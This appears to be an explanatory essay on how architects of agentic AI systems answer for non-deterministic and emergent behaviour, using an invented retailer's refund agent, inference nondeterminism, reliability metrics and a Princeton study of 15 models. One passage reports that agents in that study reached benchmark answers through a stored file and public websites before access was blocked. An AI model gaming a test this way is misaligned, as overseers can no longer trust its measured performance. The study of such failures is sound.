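# How AI architects answer for non-deterministic and emergent behaviour in agentic systems

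## Agentic systems and what their architects answer for

An AI agent is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) running in a loop. On each pass, the model chooses an action, the software around it carries out that action through a tool, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. An agentic system is one or more agents together with the tools, data, code and people around them. Companies use these systems to answer customers, write software and handle routine office work. The AI architect is the person or team that decides how the parts of the system fit together, whatever their job title.

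The architect's job is awkward because the same request can lead an agent to different actions on different occasions, and several agents working together can produce results that nobody specified for any of them. When something goes wrong, the architect is an obvious person to ask for an explanation. It is much less obvious what architects can honestly answer for when they neither chose the action nor could have predicted it.

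### One refund, step by step

An invented retailer's customer-service agent receives 10,000 requests a day, looks up orders and issues refunds. The job is realistic. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang name customer support as one of two particularly promising uses for agents and list refunds among the actions software can handle. One of the retailer's customers writes that her kettle arrived cracked, gives the order number and asks for a refund.

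1. The orchestration layer opens a case. This is the software that sequences model calls and tool calls, keeps their state and handles errors. It assembles one long text from the retailer's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
2. It sends the text to the model. The model has no direct access to the order database, so it returns a tool call: a short structured text that names a function ("look up order") and supplies the order number.
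3. The orchestration layer runs the function and adds the result to the text: one kettle, £40, delivered six days ago, no earlier refund.
4. It calls the model again with the longer text. This time the model returns a tool call for a £40 refund.
5. Before any money moves, a policy check compares the proposal with the order. A policy check is a rule that code outside the model enforces. The customer paid £40, and only refunds above £100 need a member of staff to approve them, so the payment goes through.
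6. A third model call produces a reply to the customer and a tool call that closes the case. The loop ends. The trace, which is the time-ordered record of the run, now holds every model call, tool call and check.

Step 4 is where an agent differs from ordinary software. Nobody wrote code that leads from a cracked kettle to a refund, and the model could have asked for a photograph or offered a replacement. The retailer's programmers could instead have written the sequence themselves: look up the order, have the model judge whether the message describes damage, and pay if it does. That would be a workflow, a sequence of steps fixed in code, some of which a model may carry out. Anthropic makes the same distinction, counts both designs as agentic systems, and recommends the simplest one that works. Usage elsewhere is looser. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA,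 Singapore's technology regulator, acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, and describes most agentic systems in companies as hybrids of fixed rules and some autonomy.

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person's approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) grades it by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The refund agent has two levels of autonomy because staff are approvers for refunds above £100 and observers for those below it.

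Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use separate scales for how freely a system acts and how much it can affect. The second scale runs from a model that can only reason about text it is given to one that can take actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. They insist that reversibility depends on the action itself. A £400 refund is no easier to recover because a manager approved it. They also argue that the two scales constrain each other, so the less often people step in to correct mistakes, the less an agent should be able to affect. This is a sensible design rule, but they support it with reasoning and two worked examples from the public sector, without measurements.

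### Why a passed test means less for an agent

The ordinary function that calculates how much the retailer owes, as price times quantity less any discount, is more predictable than the agent. Testing never proves a program free of bugs, and timing or network faults can make conventional software erratic too. But a programmer who tests this function on one order learns what it will return for that order next year, provided nobody changes the code. She can also read the code to see which untested orders follow the same path. If the function treats day 30 and day 31 after delivery differently, two tests cover the boundary.

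Agents are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs or actions, so passing a test once doesn't show that an agent will pass it again. The kettle message might lead to a refund on Monday and a request for a photograph on Tuesday. The code also has no branch that someone could read to confirm that a differently worded complaint will get the same treatment. In the position paper *From Determinism to Delegation*, Alenezi (2026) describes this as a move from binary to statistical correctness. The team measures how often the agent succeeds and then has to decide whether that is often enough for the setting, since a 94% success rate can be fine in one and useless in another.

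An agent can pass a test without an error and still make many errors in use. Suppose the retailer's team runs 300 representative requests and finds no wrong refunds. An agent that gives a wrong refund once in a hundred requests would still pass that test about one time in twenty, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05. At 10,000 requests a day, that agent would give about 100 wrong refunds daily. The 300 clean runs are decent evidence about the error rate, but they don't help the team work out which customers would be affected.

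Longer tasks are more likely to fail. If a task needs *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Alenezi gives the example of a 95% success rate per step, which falls to about 36% over 20 steps. At that rate, even the three model calls in the kettle case would all succeed only 86% of the time. Alenezi treats the formula as an upper bound, which seems too strong. If mistakes cluster in the same difficult cases, more runs succeed than the formula predicts, and an agent that notices a failed step can sometimes retry it. Still, reliability does fall as tasks get longer, which explains why a model that looks excellent on single questions can disappoint on long tasks.

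Agentic systems also drift. Customers start asking for different things, and the company that supplies the model may update it, so last month's results may not hold for the current system.

Testing each part alone also misses emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole system that arises from interactions and that nobody specified for any part. For example, the retailer might add a second agent that sends a £10 voucher to anyone who has to write in twice about the same order. The refund agent often asks for photographs, so many customers would write in a second time just to send one. Thousands of them would get vouchers despite having nothing further to complain about, even though both agents were following their instructions. Safin and Balta, drawing on earlier work by Miehling and colleagues, point out that evaluating the individual models cannot capture such behaviour.

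### What the architect decides, and what others decide

The international standard *Software, systems and enterprise — Architecture description* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022) defines architecture as the "fundamental concepts or properties of an entity in its environment", together with the principles that govern how people build and change it. For the refund agent, the environment includes the payment service and the staff who approve large refunds. The standard defines architecting to cover the whole life of a system, including certifying that others have implemented the design properly, so the architect still has work to do after delivering the design.

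*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) divides an agentic system into a model that proposes actions and components that validate, carry out, limit and record them. Its running example is an agent that looks after a fleet of electric service vehicles. When an overheating alert arrives, the model suggests a cause and a remedy, and other components check the suggestion against policy and test it in a simulation. If every check passes, the system may reduce the vehicle's power, which it can later reverse. Otherwise, it does nothing to the vehicle and calls a person.

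Nowaczyk concludes from this that reliability is chiefly a property of the architecture. The example illustrates the claim but doesn't test it. There is also reason for caution because, according to Safin and Balta, the model's own capability limits what any architecture around it can achieve. For example, a policy check that can stop a £4,000 refund on a £40 kettle can't make a weak model better at telling whether a photograph shows a crack.

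The architect's main decisions for the refund agent look like this:

| Decision | Setting for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Model | One provider's model, at a fixed version until the team has tested the next |
| Tools | Look up an order, pay a refund, close a case, pass a case to staff |
| Permissions | Refunds only on the order in question, never more in total than the customer paid |
| Step limit | Ten model calls per request, after which staff take over |
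| Approval gate | Refunds above £100 in total on one order wait for a person's decision |
| Records | A trace of every run |

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a study of 70 agent-system projects, found recurring decisions about tools, context, delegation and control of execution. A harness is everything developers build around a model to instruct, constrain and check it, including the orchestration layer.

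The people who make these decisions often have a title other than architect. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organisations, and 12 of the 20 were applied scientists. In a focus group that van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) describe in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, one participant said, "Whoever did the harness, did the architecture". An analyst in Forrester's *Architecture Is On The Hook For GenAI Success* says that generative AI makes architecture "unmistakably accountable for success", but that is an opinion about who should get the blame and credit.

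Much lies outside the architect's control. The model provider trains the model and decides when to change or withdraw it. Providers also write the contract terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) found that nine providers of AI coding tools consistently leave responsibility for correctness with the user. At the retailer, the business owner (say, the head of customer service) decides who deserves a refund. The operator runs the system day to day, watches for problems and can pause it. An executive decides whether to deploy the agent and whether to pay for enough staff to review the large refunds.

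These boundaries are not always clear in practice. The architect builds the £100 threshold into the design, but the amount depends on how much risk the business owner will tolerate. It seems fair to ask the architect whether the gate works and the owner why it is set at £100. IMDA warns that accountability can become diffuse when many parties are involved, and recommends clearly defining each party's responsibilities, including those of outside vendors.

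### Accountability as a relation

Responsibility, accountability and liability are distinct, though everyday speech blurs them. Responsibility for a task is the duty to do it. For example, one of the retailer's developers is responsible for writing the check that sends each refund to the card that paid. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The three can fall on different parties. If the check fails and refunds go to strangers' cards, the developer was responsible for the check, the architect has to account for a design in which one faulty check could misdirect refunds, and the retailer still owes its customers their money. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on compensation for harm that agents cause, leaves open how the law should divide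 liability among an agent's user, its developer and the design of the system.

The definition of accountability used here comes from Mark Bovens, a public administration scholar writing about European Union officials. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Giving an account therefore has three stages: informing, debating and judging. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. But Bovens holds that they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

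This definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes transparency and control, which companies might like to count as accountability. A public dashboard gives nobody in particular a duty to examine it. A policy check controls the agent without anyone having to explain anything to anyone else. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a mechanism, which is the relation defined here, from accountability as a virtue, a good quality that people ascribe to an organisation. A retailer that advertises "accountable AI" may mean only the virtue.

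When the architect is the actor, the retailer's risk committee can be the forum. For example, the agent might refund 400 kettles that had nothing wrong with them, because wording that worked for one dishonest customer spread online. The architect would show the committee the traces and the recorded reasons for the design. The committee would ask why the agent could pay without seeing a photograph and why nobody noticed for nine days. It would then reach a judgement, and might order a redesign or take the next project away from the architect. If the retailer has no body that can ask those questions, the architect may well be blamed, but there is no accountability by Bovens's definition.

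The agent can't take the actor's place. A model will produce a justification whenever someone asks for one, but no consequence reaches it.

It is harder to settle which human should be the actor, since many people contribute to a bad refund. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways of dealing with it. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for everyone, or judge each person by his or her own contribution. He considers the last the most morally adequate. It also takes the most work, since someone must establish who contributed what, and he notes that courts often go straight to the organisation to avoid this. This suggests that outsiders will probably pursue the retailer, while inside the company the architect should answer only for the design.

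Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, make that inquiry more concrete. Their subject is coding agents, and they break the actor's side of Bovens's relation into five things that one can look for after the event. For the £40 kettle the answers would be:

- **Authority:** the permissions that the architect set.
- **Execution:** the agent, through the payment service.
- **Verification:** a policy check, and no person.
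- **Consequence:** the retailer bears the cost.
- **Record:** the trace.

That list is useful to a risk committee, but it can't replace one. Farrag and Saber say that the forum is outside the documents they studied.

A serious objection to holding architects answerable is that they cannot say in advance what the model will do with a given message, and often can't fully explain it afterwards. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. Bovens's wording offers an answer, because it requires actors to justify their own conduct. The architect didn't choose to refund those 400 kettles, but did choose to let the agent pay up to £100 without approval, and chose what the checks would look for. Anyone can work out the consequences of those choices beforehand. If each request concerns one order, the agent can pay out at most £1 million without approval on a day of 10,000 requests,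 and a daily cap in the code would reduce that to an amount the retailer can afford to lose.

If no one can predict each action, an architect might instead answer for the range of actions the agent may take, the chance of detecting a bad one and the means of undoing it. The first looks the most tractable, at least while the checks work and no second agent is issuing vouchers. The other two depend on how quickly somebody notices and whether the money is still there to recover.

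## Why the same task can turn out differently, and how this is measured

If the kettle message leads to a refund on Monday and a request for a photograph on Tuesday, the cause could be a random draw, the arithmetic on the model provider's server, a new version of the model, a change in the order record, or a tiny early difference that grew. The architect needs to know which, because the remedies differ and other people control some of them.

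### Random draws

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). At each step, it gives a score to every token that could come next. Software on the server turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Engineers call this sampling, and a tool call of 30 tokens takes 30 draws.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the token with the highest score. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refund with a score of 2 and one that begins a request for a photograph with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the refund token is drawn 73% of the time. At 0.5 it is drawn 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. As the temperature approaches zero,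 its probability approaches 100%, so at a setting of zero the software takes the highest-scoring token without a random draw.

Many customers can't set the temperature to zero. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and ignores any value the caller sends. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may be most accurate at a temperature above zero. Where the provider allows it, a team can instead fix the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that the same draws come up again. But the same draws give the same tokens only if the scores are the same, and often they aren't.

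### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. With room for three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact answer of 1,253.4 doesn't fit. Each addition can introduce a small rounding error, which depends on which numbers the computer adds together.

An extreme case makes this visible. Write 1e20 for a 1 followed by 20 zeros, and compare two sums that ought to be equal:

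- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0. The usual format keeps about 16 significant digits, and near 1e20 the numbers it can represent are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 therefore rounds straight back to 1e20, and the subtraction leaves nothing.
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. The two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 never meets a number big enough to swallow it.

Both examples come from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025. He also added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model adds thousands of products to compute each score, so the order of addition can shift the scores slightly.

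Horace He found that the order of additions changes between runs mainly because the batch size changes. To save money, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and then combines their partial totals. This groups the numbers differently, which changes the rounding. Many engineers had blamed the GPUs themselves, on the theory that thousands of cores finish in an unpredictable order. He's tests showed that this theory is mostly wrong, because a GPU that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results every time.

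No information passes between the requests, but the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which the retailer can't see. The same message could get one answer at noon and another at 3 a.m. because the server was handling a different number of requests.

Usually the top token leads by a wide margin and the rounding makes no difference, but it matters when two tokens are almost tied. He asked a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to tell him about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

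These variations can change decisions as well as wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, with nothing else changed. The text of the response changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so a team that tracked only the average would have missed these changes. If a refund agent behaved similarly, different customers would get the wrong decision at different times of day while the overall success rate stayed steady.

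The GPUs are another hidden setting, besides load. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing their number or version changes responses. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning.

### What it costs to remove the batch effect

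He's remedy was batch-invariant computation, in which the software groups the additions for each request in the same way whatever else is in the batch. This is hardest for attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. Ordinary software chooses how many pieces to split the earlier text into based on how many cores it has to keep busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. He's method fixes the size of the pieces instead, so the same 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

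With the batch-invariant software, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but it ran more slowly. A test on a small model took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, soon added modes based on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang. Later measurements under other conditions look considerably worse. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when one request that needed a deterministic answer shared a server with ten ordinary ones, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) reports throughput losses of up to 74%.

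The most recent figures, from November 2026, come from Xin and colleagues, who ran two models on several GPUs. They found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, with the worst results on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Their system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast routines but fixes in advance which ones the server will use, so the batch no longer affects the choice. But someone has to tune Detent for the expected traffic. In the worst case they tested, settings tuned for one kind of traffic took more than four times as long on another.

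So the slowdown is no longer a fundamental obstacle, though it is still large in the modes most teams could switch on today. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation labels its mode a beta. Findings on how well these modes work also conflict. *Vosti* (2026) reports mismatches in both modes after varying the batch size and the way the server divides and reuses text. Xin and colleagues also varied the batch and the reuse of earlier text, but found no mismatches. The two teams may have used different versions or settings.

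A retailer can make this trade-off itself if it runs an open model on its own servers, but if it rents a model over the internet, the provider has to offer the option.

### A different model, a different order record

Providers often replace their models. Rabanser and colleagues warn that each update can change an agent's reliability in ways that accuracy doesn't capture. For example, a new version might raise the share of correct refund decisions from 94% to 95% but start to fail on damaged electrical goods, which the old version always handled well. An update can also change what the caller controls. Temperature, for instance, stopped having any effect in Claude Opus 4.7, so a team that relied on setting it to zero would have lost that control without changing its own code.

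Keeping the model at a fixed version, as the retailer does, puts off the problem until the provider withdraws that version. Even with a fixed version, a new GPU or a new release of the serving software can change how the arithmetic is rounded. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats test results as evidence about the exact configuration tested. It recommends that the team document any change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow and retest the affected parts.

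Data and tools also vary, and here the agent may be right to act differently. If the customer sends the same message on day 6 and again on day 31, the order record will have changed in between. It will also have changed if the customer repeats the request after the first refund has gone through. The model receives the whole assembled text, including tool results, so two identical messages from a customer are rarely identical inputs.

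Other changes should not affect the result but sometimes do. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a flight database that, after an update, returns the same fields in a new order and writes dates as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15". An agent that relied on the old layout might read the wrong departure time. A tool can also time out, and an agent that handles this badly might treat the missing reply as a sign that the order it was looking up does not exist.

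### How a small difference becomes a different action

A changed token alters some wording in a chatbot, but in an agent it can change which function the model calls. Suppose the scores for "refund" and "ask for a photograph" are almost tied on the kettle case. If rounding tips the choice towards the photograph and the customer sends a blurred one, the next model call starts from a text that includes it. By the third call, this run has little in common with one that chose the refund. No step involved a large error, and someone reading the trace of the photograph run would find each decision reasonable given what came before it.

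How far such differences spread depends partly on how many courses of action are open to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues reworded tasks and found that most leading models coped well in a customer-service simulation, where only a few sequences of tool calls make sense. On open-ended research questions, the same kind of rewording sharply reduced the accuracy of several models. The researchers suggest that an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run an entirely different web search and then build on the misunderstanding. This is plausible, though they didn't isolate the cause. If it is right, the refund agent should be less affected, because it has only four tools.

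Many differences between runs are harmless. If one run checks the delivery date before the price and another does the reverse, the customer gets the same £40. Requiring identical sequences of actions would create extra work for the architect without changing what the customer sees, although it might give an auditor less varied traces to read.

### Why identical answers aren't enough

Even if the retailer removed every source of variation, so that the same complete input always led to the same action, the agent could still be wrong. If it misread the returns policy and refused the kettle refund, it would refuse it every time it received the same input.

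Determinism does little for accuracy. In Xin and colleagues' maths test, the Qwen model solved 93.6% of the problems in SGLang's deterministic mode and 93.7% to 94.0% in standard mode. This is to be expected, because fixing the order of addition repeats the same rounding errors on every run, and there is no reason for those errors to favour correct answers.

Determinism also doesn't help when customers describe the same problem in different words. "My kettle arrived cracked" and "kettle came w/ a crack in it" are different inputs, so a guarantee about identical inputs doesn't cover them. The agent might pay one customer and question the other, and give each message the same result every time. Customers almost never send the same text twice, so consistency across different wordings matters more to the retailer than consistency on identical inputs.

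Determinism is still useful for debugging. If a developer reruns a failed case and gets the same failure, she can change one thing and see whether the failure goes away. Determinism also removes one source of noise from comparisons between two versions of an agent. To work out what happened in a past case, she can often have the orchestration layer replay the recorded results without calling the model again.

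### Measuring how often an agent repeats itself

Most teams can't remove the variation, so they need to measure it by running each test task several times. Three measures are common. Let *p* be the probability that the agent succeeds at a given task, and suppose the runs are independent.

- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, or 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all *k* runs succeed, or *p*ᵏ.
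- **Outcome consistency** is (2*p* − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

A team calculates each of these for every task, then averages over the tasks. In practice *p* is unknown, so the team estimates it as the share of runs that succeeded. If the team has more than *k* runs of a task, it can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded.

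The formula for consistency comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*). This variance is never more than 0.25, so dividing it by 0.25 gives a measure of inconsistency between 0 and 1. Subtracting that from 1 gives the consistency, *C* = (2*p* − 1)². Two runs of the same task will agree with probability (1 + *C*)/2.

The following table compares three agents on ten tasks.

| Agent | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
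|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at each task 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds at nine tasks, always fails at one | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Always fails at all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two agents would score the same on an ordinary benchmark, but the retailer would probably prefer the second because its failures are predictable. If the one failing task is a refund on an order paid partly by gift card, the architect can send all such orders to staff. The first agent's failures follow no pattern that would let the architect do this. If five customers make the same complaint about a cracked kettle, there is a 41% chance that it will handle at least one of them wrongly.

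The third agent shows why nobody should report consistency alone. The second agent may carry a related risk, because other customers can exploit a consistent mistake in one customer's favour, as with the 400 undamaged kettles.

But inconsistency can also reward dishonesty. Suppose the agent wrongly accepts a false claim 10% of the time. A customer who submits that claim five times, with no check on repeat requests, has a 41% chance of getting the money. The relevant measure for this customer is pass@5.

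pass^k also depends heavily on what counts as success. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all the repeated runs succeed, with the requirement that each run also leaves stored data correct and causes no collateral damage. By that standard a correct refund fails if the agent also overwrote the customer's address.

### When step errors multiply, and when they don't

The same arithmetic explains why success rates are lower on longer tasks. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right and errors are independent, about 60% of ten-step runs (0.95¹⁰) finish without an error. If errors are not independent, the share can be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

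The upper figure applies when all the errors fall on the same cases. For example, 5% of orders might have corrupted records that make every step fail, while every step succeeds on the other 95%. The lower figure applies when no run has more than one error. Each of the ten steps then fails on a different 5% of runs, so half of all runs contain an error. Some requests are harder than others, which tends to raise the result above 60%, though perhaps not by much. If half the orders are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 91%, the average per step is still 95%, but about 65% of runs succeed.

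The estimate may also be too high because developers often test each step from a clean start, whereas the eighth step of a real case begins with a long text full of earlier tool results. Retries can make the estimate too low. If the agent notices every failed step and retries it once, with a fresh 95% chance of success, about 98% of ten-step runs succeed. But if the step failed because the photograph is blurred, the second attempt will probably fail as well.

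Treating errors as independent is most dangerous when it makes a system look safe. Suppose the retailer adds two model-based checks, each of which misses 5% of wrong refunds. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one wrong refund in 400. If both checks use the same model, they may miss the same refunds, and as many as one in 20 could get past both. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence of independence, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A team can test for independence by running both checks on the same wrong refunds and counting how many get past both.

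### What happened when researchers tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the fullest attempt to measure this. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve metrics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026.

The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions it took from GAIA require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, and changes bookings or pays refunds under a written policy. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

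Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, so that any variation would come from sources other than sampling. Reasoning models had no temperature setting and ran on their defaults.

| Dimension | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five identical runs, comparing outcomes, actions and use of resources | Modest, with little improvement in newer models |
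| Robustness | Five rewordings of each task, injected tool faults, changed data formats | High for faults and formats, very uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Average confidence is more accurate in newer models, but a weak guide to which tasks failed |
| Safety | Another model reads the traces for broken rules and grades the harm | Fewer violations in newer models, most often wrong charges or refunds |

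The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The amount of compute they used on identical tasks also varied a good deal, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to budget for. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so they vary more between runs.

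The rewordings were realistic, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. They hurt many models' performance more than the technical faults did, which the team found counterintuitive. The fault test may have been milder than it sounds, though. It injected a fault into 20% of calls, but the published pseudocode then makes up to three recovery attempts, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. At those rates, only about 2% of calls end in a lasting failure.

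On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at picking out the failures, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Until these ratings improve, it is safer for the retailer's agent to pass a case to staff because of something checkable, such as the amount or a missing photograph, than because its stated confidence is low.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores online. It covers the same 15 models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it has no data on models released since May 2026. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

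The tracker's table also gives reasons to be careful with the headline. Accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, though the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. The reliability range is compressed at the bottom because inaccurate agents can still get much of the score. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly because it fails the same tasks every time. It also gets a perfect 1.00 for robustness to faults, because that metric divides accuracy with faults by accuracy without them, and the agent had little accuracy to lose. A slower rise in such a score doesn't by itself show that reliability is harder to improve than accuracy.

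Five runs per task is also a small sample. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a consistency of 0.64, but estimates from five runs would average about 0.71. For a task that succeeds half the time, the true consistency is 0, but the estimates would average 0.2. The team intends the metric to describe the runs it observed, which is a fair choice, but someone deciding whether to trust an agent with refunds cares about how it will perform in future runs.

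Earlier figures from this project need even more caution. The preprint's formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so an agent that succeeded in four of the five scored zero, whereas the corrected formula gives it 0.36. The team also found that agents could reach some of GAIA's answers in a file stored alongside the task and on public websites, and blocked access to both before producing the final results.

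The study's stated limitations include using only two benchmarks with one harness for each, so a better harness might have produced different results. A language model judged safety, and its judgements can be wrong. The choice of metrics was partly subjective. One could add that 26 airline tasks are a weak basis for conclusions about customer service, since each task accounts for almost 4% of the score.

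A more basic objection is that consistency will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, accept this in principle but think that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. For the retailer, that means between ten failures a day and one every ten days. They doubt that current agents are on course to reach that level. They concede that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before. That expectation is reasonable, but they offer it as a judgement, and the data don't settle whether it is right.

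They advise companies to build their own tests, which the retailer could do fairly cheaply. It might run each of 200 past requests five times as written and once in each of five rewordings, using a copy of the order database and a payment tool that moves no money. That makes 2,000 runs, a fifth of one day's traffic. How good the results must be before release is a separate decision about risk. In the runs that use the original wording, the order data and tool replies stay fixed, so any variation must come from the model and its server. If those runs agree and the reworded ones don't, deterministic serving would be a waste of money, and the architect should look at how the agent interprets what customers write.

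## Unplanned behaviour when agents interact

A test with fixed order data and fixed tool replies measures one agent in a stable environment, but in live use other agents keep changing that environment. If the refund agent asks 1,000 customers a day for photographs and they all reply, the voucher agent described earlier will send out £10,000 a day in unintended vouchers.

### Telling emergence from bad luck and bad instructions

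An architect who notices the voucher bill has three possible explanations. An agent may be varying at random, as any agent does. It may have a specification error, meaning that its instructions ask for the wrong thing. Or the behaviour may be emergent, a product of the interaction. An experiment can usually separate them:

1. Run each agent alone, many times, on the inputs its designers expected, with fixed replies in place of the other agents. A fault that comes and goes on the same input is random variation. A fault that appears nearly every time points to the instructions, or to the way the model reads them.
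2. Run the agents together on the same requests. If the behaviour was absent from the separate runs, or much rarer there, the interaction is producing it.
3. Cut the connections one at a time. If the vouchers stop once replies to photograph requests no longer count as a second message, the architect has found the link.

A behaviour can appear when an agent runs alone on recorded inputs and still be emergent, because those inputs may not be "inputs its designers expected". Suppose a tester copies a live case, with two messages about one kettle, and gives it to the voucher agent alone. The agent sends a voucher. It would always have done so in that situation, but the refund agent put a thousand customers a day into it.

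### How interaction produces it

Unplanned behaviour can start with an error that later agents treat as fact. Suppose the retailer gives photographs to a separate agent, which writes a one-line summary for the refund agent. The photograph is blurred and the kettle might be cracked, but the summary reads "cracked kettle". The refund agent then pays, which is correct given the evidence it has. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a real case from a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

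Shared memory can turn one such error into many. If the refund agent saves a note that this supplier's kettles arrive cracked, later runs will read it, accept weaker claims and save more notes. Each note looks like new evidence, but they all trace back to one customer. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for governing companies' agents, describes such chains using *k*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If *k* stays constant and below 1, each original failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *k*) failures, including itself. That is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *k* stays at 1 or above, the average total grows without limit until something outside the chain stops it.

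Agents can also work against each other because their goals conflict. For example, the retailer might tell the refund agent to close cases quickly and a stock agent to keep write-offs low. Both agents could be meeting their targets while the refund agent approves a return, the stock agent cancels it, and the refund agent approves it again after the customer complains.

Such conflicts are harder to see when the agents belong to different companies, because neither company can read the other's instructions or records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that occur only when agents are separated in this way, such as an agent never discovering what another can do. The retailer's agent might write off broken kettles for months without learning that the courier's agent could reimburse the retailer.

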